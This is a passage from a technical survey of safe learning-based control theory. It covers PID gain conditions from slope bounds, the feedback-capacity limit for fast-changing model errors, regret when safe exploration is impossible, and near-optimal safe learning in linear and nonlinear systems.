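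The certificate also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the controlled system, which Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate at 1.43 from sampled slopes. As they note, sampling gives only a lower bound on the constant, so the barrier function in their example isn't fully certified. Raising the constant by 10% as a precaution would require about 18% more samples in their example. With 12 states, the same increase would almost triple the number of samples.

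## What does a controller give up by relying on a bound?

Relying on a bound on the model error limits a controller even when the bound is correct. If the error can change too quickly, no controller can stabilise the machine, however much data it stores. If the error changes slowly enough, the controller must still guard against errors that may not exist until it has evidence to rule them out. In the earlier scalar example, one more measurement near the edge provided that evidence, but in other systems the safety constraint prevents the controller from collecting enough.

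### Choosing PID gains from slope bounds

For a simple mechanical system, bounds on the slopes of the unknown dynamics are enough to choose a working controller in advance. Let x be the position and v the velocity, with

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = f(x, v) + u,

where f is unknown. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the most common type in industry, calculates its input from the distance e to the target, the accumulated distance and the rate of change:

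u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d de/dt.

Zhao and Guo (2016), in *On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, prove that for any known Lipschitz constant, however large, some fixed gains bring every such machine to any target from any starting state. In 2017 they gave an explicit condition. Suppose the slope of f with respect to position is at most L₁, and its slope with respect to velocity is at most L₂ in size. With k_i > 0, k_p > L₁ and k_d > L₂, the gains work for every such f if

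(k_p − L₁)(k_d − L₂) > k_i + L₂√(k_i(k_d + L₂)).

Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, prove that the square-root term is unnecessary. The exact condition is k_i > 0, k_p > L₁ and

(k_p − L₁)(k_d − L₂) > k_i.

These conditions can't be weakened, because the bounds allow f = L₁x + L₂v, and they are the standard stability conditions for that linear system. The hard part of the proof is showing that gains that work for this system also work for every nonlinear f within the bounds.

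With L₁ = L₂ = 1, k_i = 1 and k_d = 2, the 2017 condition requires k_p above 3.73. *A Less Conservative Sufficient Condition for PID Stabilization* (Yao, 2026) lowers this to 2.40, and the exact condition requires only 2. All three conditions use the same bounds on f, so almost half of the original gain came from the conservative proof and not from relying on a bound.

PID control also works from a rate bound without an anchor given in advance, because its integral term supplies one during operation. *Exact PID and PI Gain Regions for Uncertain Non-Affine MIMO Systems* (2026) points out that bounds on slopes place no limit on a constant push. The integral term keeps growing until the input cancels that push at the target, so the controller learns the one value of f that it needs.

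The machine can move a long way while the integral term builds up. If f is a constant push and the machine starts at rest at its target, doubling the push doubles the largest deviation. So although the slope bounds guarantee that the machine reaches the target, they don't guarantee that it avoids a wall on the way. They also don't guarantee a speed of convergence. For f = −x³, Zhao and colleagues show that no admissible gains make the state converge exponentially from every starting point.

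The guarantee also depends on the structure of the system. In a third-order system, the input changes the acceleration's rate of change. Zhao and Guo prove that for such systems, no fixed PID gains work for every f with a given Lipschitz constant L. For example, if f equals L times the acceleration, the system is unstable for any choice of gains, because a PID controller doesn't measure acceleration and so can't counteract this term directly.

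For machines that move in several directions, Xiang and Zhao (2025) derive one sufficient set of gains and another necessary set in *Necessary and Sufficient PID Gain Regions for Global Stabilization*. Zhao and colleagues show that the simple condition above is exact if the cross-effects are symmetric, so that moving north affects the eastward force as much as moving east affects the northward force. Without symmetry, an upper bound on the slopes doesn't limit forces that push the machine sideways, and no fixed gains work for all such forces.

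### Errors that change too fast to learn

A digital controller can't tolerate an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because it has to hold each input for a whole time step. Xie and Guo found the exact limit in 2000 for the system

y⁺ = f(y) + u + w,

where f is completely unknown and w is bounded noise. If the engineer has a nominal model, the input can cancel the known part, and f is then the model error. As *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) summarises the result, a stabilising feedback law exists for the whole class exactly when a type of Lipschitz constant is below

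3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91.

This generalised Lipschitz constant L describes how fast f changes over long distances. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (2026) characterises it by the bound |f(y) − f(y′)| ≤ L|y − y′| + c, where c is finite. Jumps and ripples of limited height don't increase L, because they can't push the state to infinity by themselves.

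A simplified argument without noise shows where the number comes from. The controller knows f only at states it has already left. Suppose the current state is a distance s outside the range of those states. The value of f there can differ from its value at the nearest known state by up to Ls, so the next state can miss the controller's aim by Ls in either direction. The safest aim is the middle of the range visited so far, including the current state. If this range has width R, the next state can land outside it by

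s⁺ = Ls − R/2.

The wider range then becomes R + s⁺. Starting with two states one unit apart, the worst case develops as follows:

| Steps | Width of visited range, L = 2.5 | Width of visited range, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 38.4 | 222 |
| 8 | 42 | 947 |

With L = 2.5, the range stops growing after seven steps. Every later state lies between two known ones, close enough to them for the controller to keep the system inside the range. With L = 3, each step takes the state so far into unknown territory that one new measurement never catches up. For the range to keep growing by a constant factor r, r must satisfy

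r² − (L + ½)r + L = 0.

For L above 1, this equation has a real solution only if L is at least 3/2 + √2, which is Xie and Guo's limit.

Storing more data doesn't raise the limit, since the theorem already allows the controller to remember everything. Yao (2026) shows in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* that, below the limit, one controller can stabilise the entire class while keeping only six past observations. Learning from those observations still helps. In the earlier one-dimensional design by Chakrabarty and colleagues, no single linear gain could handle every error once L reached 1. A controller that learns can tolerate an L almost three times as large.

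A faster controller can also help. The survey *Exploring the capability and limits of the feedback mechanism* gives a sufficient condition for a continuous system with sampled measurements: the slope of the error times the sampling period is below log 4, or about 1.39. If the slope is 10 per second, a sampling period below about 0.139 seconds is enough.

These results concern whether the state stays bounded (stability), not how large the bound is. With L = 2.5, well within the limit, the visited range in the example still grew to 42 times its original width. A machine that had to stay within a range of 20 could have failed on the fifth step.

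### When the controller can't test safely for long enough

A safe and stable controller can still perform badly if it treats a healthy machine as a faulty one. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies when a controller can avoid this. The controllers it considers must be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. Their regret is the reward they lose compared with a controller that knows the true model and obeys the same safety limit.

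In one of his examples, a device runs for T steps. At each step the controller chooses a command u, here between 0 and 1, and earns a reward of u. The command may also heat the device, which uses up its thermal headroom H:

H⁺ = H − θu².

H must never fall below zero. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never heats up, while a worn one has θ = 1. θ is unknown, and the controller can only measure θu with random noise of standard deviation σ = 1. Suppose H starts at 4 and T is 1,000.

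As long as wear on the device can't be ruled out, the squares of all commands so far must add up to at most 4. The best policy under this limit spreads the commands evenly, at 0.063 per step, and earns a total reward of 63. If the device were known to be healthy, the controller would earn 1,000.

To earn more than 63, the controller must rule out wear. Saligrama measures the controller's evidence in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A measurement with command u provides u²/2 nats on average, so the limit on the commands limits the total evidence to 2 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1. He allows a violation probability of at most 1/T², which is one in a million here, and reaching that certainty takes about 13.8 nats, well above the 2-nat limit.

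Smaller commands don't help, because the evidence they produce and the headroom they use both grow with the square of the command, u². A single large command doesn't help either, because its measurement arrives only after the headroom is gone. Saligrama uses "commitment" for the first action after which a worn device has no safe continuation, and only evidence obtained before that action counts.

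With these numbers, his theorem implies that a safe controller can commit on a healthy device in at most about 18% of runs, so on average it loses at least 770 of the 937 units of reward at stake. Longer runs make this worse. The evidence needed grows as 2 log T while the evidence available stays at 2 nats, so regret grows in proportion to T. This applies when a healthy device has no heat limit. If the better device also wears slightly, its headroom limits the reward it can produce, and regret grows only as √T.

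A more severe fault can be easier to rule out. If θ were 10 for a worn device, the squares could add up to only 0.4, but the available evidence would be 20 nats, more than the 13.8 needed. The controller could then detect the fault before using up the headroom. But if θ can take any value between 0 and 10, mild wear is still hard to rule out. A tighter upper bound on the fault therefore improves the cautious policy, but it doesn't necessarily make learning easier.

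### Changes that make safe learning possible

Small changes to the device remove the obstacle. For example, if the device recovers 0.1 units of headroom per step, safe commands can provide another 0.05 nats per step, and the controller reaches 13.8 nats after about 236 steps. It can then run a healthy device at full power from then on.

Even without cooling, a sensor can work if it measures the remaining headroom instead of the heating, with the same noise. A test that would use one unit on a worn device leaves a lasting one-unit difference in headroom between the two possibilities. The controller can then stop testing and keep reading the sensor. Each reading provides half a nat of information, and about 28 readings are enough.

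Partial evidence can also be useful. In another of Saligrama's examples, a fault is in one of eight places, and the controller has to narrow down the list before a deadline. In simulations with 36 measurements, the list was narrowed to 3.6 places on average. The reward per step was then 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the cautious policy and 1 for a controller given the location. The true location stayed on the list in all 100,000 trials.

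Saligrama also gives a general condition under which safe learning succeeds. The controller needs an experiment that is safe under every plausible model, provides new information each time, and returns the system to a state from which it can repeat the experiment. If information accumulates steadily and the lost reward is at most proportional to the estimation error, regret grows only as √(T log T), so the average loss per step tends to zero.

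His example is a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall and brakes as hard as it can. The braking strength is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The controller first chooses a speed that is safe for the weakest brakes. The braking that keeps the vehicle safe also provides a noisy measurement of the braking strength at each stop, and the controller raises the speed according to the lower end of its confidence interval.

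Using the best estimate instead of the lower end would be unsafe, because the estimate is too high half of the time and the vehicle would hit the wall in those runs. More data would make the collisions gentler but not less frequent.

### Approaching the best cost in linear systems

Several results show that safe controllers can approach the best possible performance in linear systems. The standard problem uses the system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are unknown, w is random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. The controller must keep the state within limits while it learns. Work from 2019 and 2021 achieved regret that grows as T^(2/3), and two later papers reduced this to √T, ignoring logarithms. Over 10,000 steps, this lowers the average regret per step from about 0.046 to 0.01 if the constants are equal. No method can improve on √T in general, because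 that lower bound holds even without safety limits.

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove the √T rate for one state and one input. They compare their controller with the best truncated linear controller, which applies u = −Kx unless that would break the safety limit, in which case it applies the input that just satisfies the limit. This comparison is more demanding than those in earlier work, because an ordinary linear controller must be cautious everywhere to be safe at the limit.

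They also find that safety limits can speed up learning when they affect the best controller and make its response nonlinear. The earlier feedback example suggests why. Data from u = −0.7x reveal only a − 0.7b, but a controller that switches to a different rule near the limits produces data that can be used to estimate a and b separately.

In *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) prove the √T rate for systems with several states and inputs. Their algorithm finds the policy that would perform best under the most favourable plausible model, then mixes it with a known safe policy until the result is certainly safe. As the estimates of A and B improve, it uses less of the safe policy.

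### Learning only as much as the task needs

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian processes to extend safe learning to nonlinear systems. Its controller learns during a single run and can't reset the machine. It chooses a plan that is safe under every model within the Gaussian process's error margins and ends in a known safe set. Under at least one of these models, the plan also passes through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain.

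When the controller plans a path to an uncertain state, it gets information even if the plan goes wrong. The machine either reaches that state and can take a measurement there, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was inaccurate along the way.

One version of the method learns the dynamics accurately enough for any task that is safe with a small margin. Another learns them only as accurately as one task requires, and stops exploring once the remaining uncertainty can no longer affect the reward much. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this second version reaches close-to-optimal performance in finite time and stays safe throughout with high probability. An exactly optimal controller generally requires full identification, even in the noise-free linear problem, so avoiding full identification usually means accepting a small loss in performance.

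They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics. Their method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. The gap is larger for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. In car racing and drone navigation experiments, they report that the method converges quickly to the best policy without loss of safety.

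### Why the results differ

The main difference between these results is what a safe experiment leaves behind.

| Setting | After a safe experiment | Safety requirement | Loss compared with the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with limited headroom | The headroom never recovers | Whole run | Grows in proportion to T |
| Repeated braking | The vehicle returns to its start | Whole run | Grows as √(T log T) |
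| Linear system, Hutchinson and colleagues | The safe policy brings the state back | Each step | Grows as √T |
| Nonlinear system, Prajapat and colleagues | The machine can return to a safe set | Whole run | Becomes small after a finite time |

As Saligrama observes, many positive results assume persistent excitation, so that safe operation keeps producing informative data. The only remaining question is how fast the controller learns. Hutchinson and colleagues meet this condition partly by assuming noise that moves the state in every direction. They also assume a known policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin, so the controller can vary its inputs slightly at every step without violating the constraints. The headroom device also has a safe policy, which is to switch off, but it provides no information about its wear while it is off.

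The methods also depend on known bounds. Hutchinson and colleagues' method requires an upper limit on the size of A and B. Prajapat and colleagues' method requires a known limit on the norm of the dynamics, a Lipschitz condition and an initial safe set. In their method, the noise sets a minimum safety margin. The controller finds only policies it can reach by gradually changing one already known to be safe, so it misses any better policy that it could reach only through unsafe ones.

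The definition of safety also affects the comparison. Hutchinson and colleagues limit only the probability of a violation at each step, so both their controller and the one they compare it with may break constraints many times over a long run. Saligrama's controller in the headroom example is allowed to break its constraint in at most one run in a million. He notes that allowing a limited amount of violation can permit the exploration that his stricter requirement rules out, and that in a related problem this allowance makes near-optimal learning possible.
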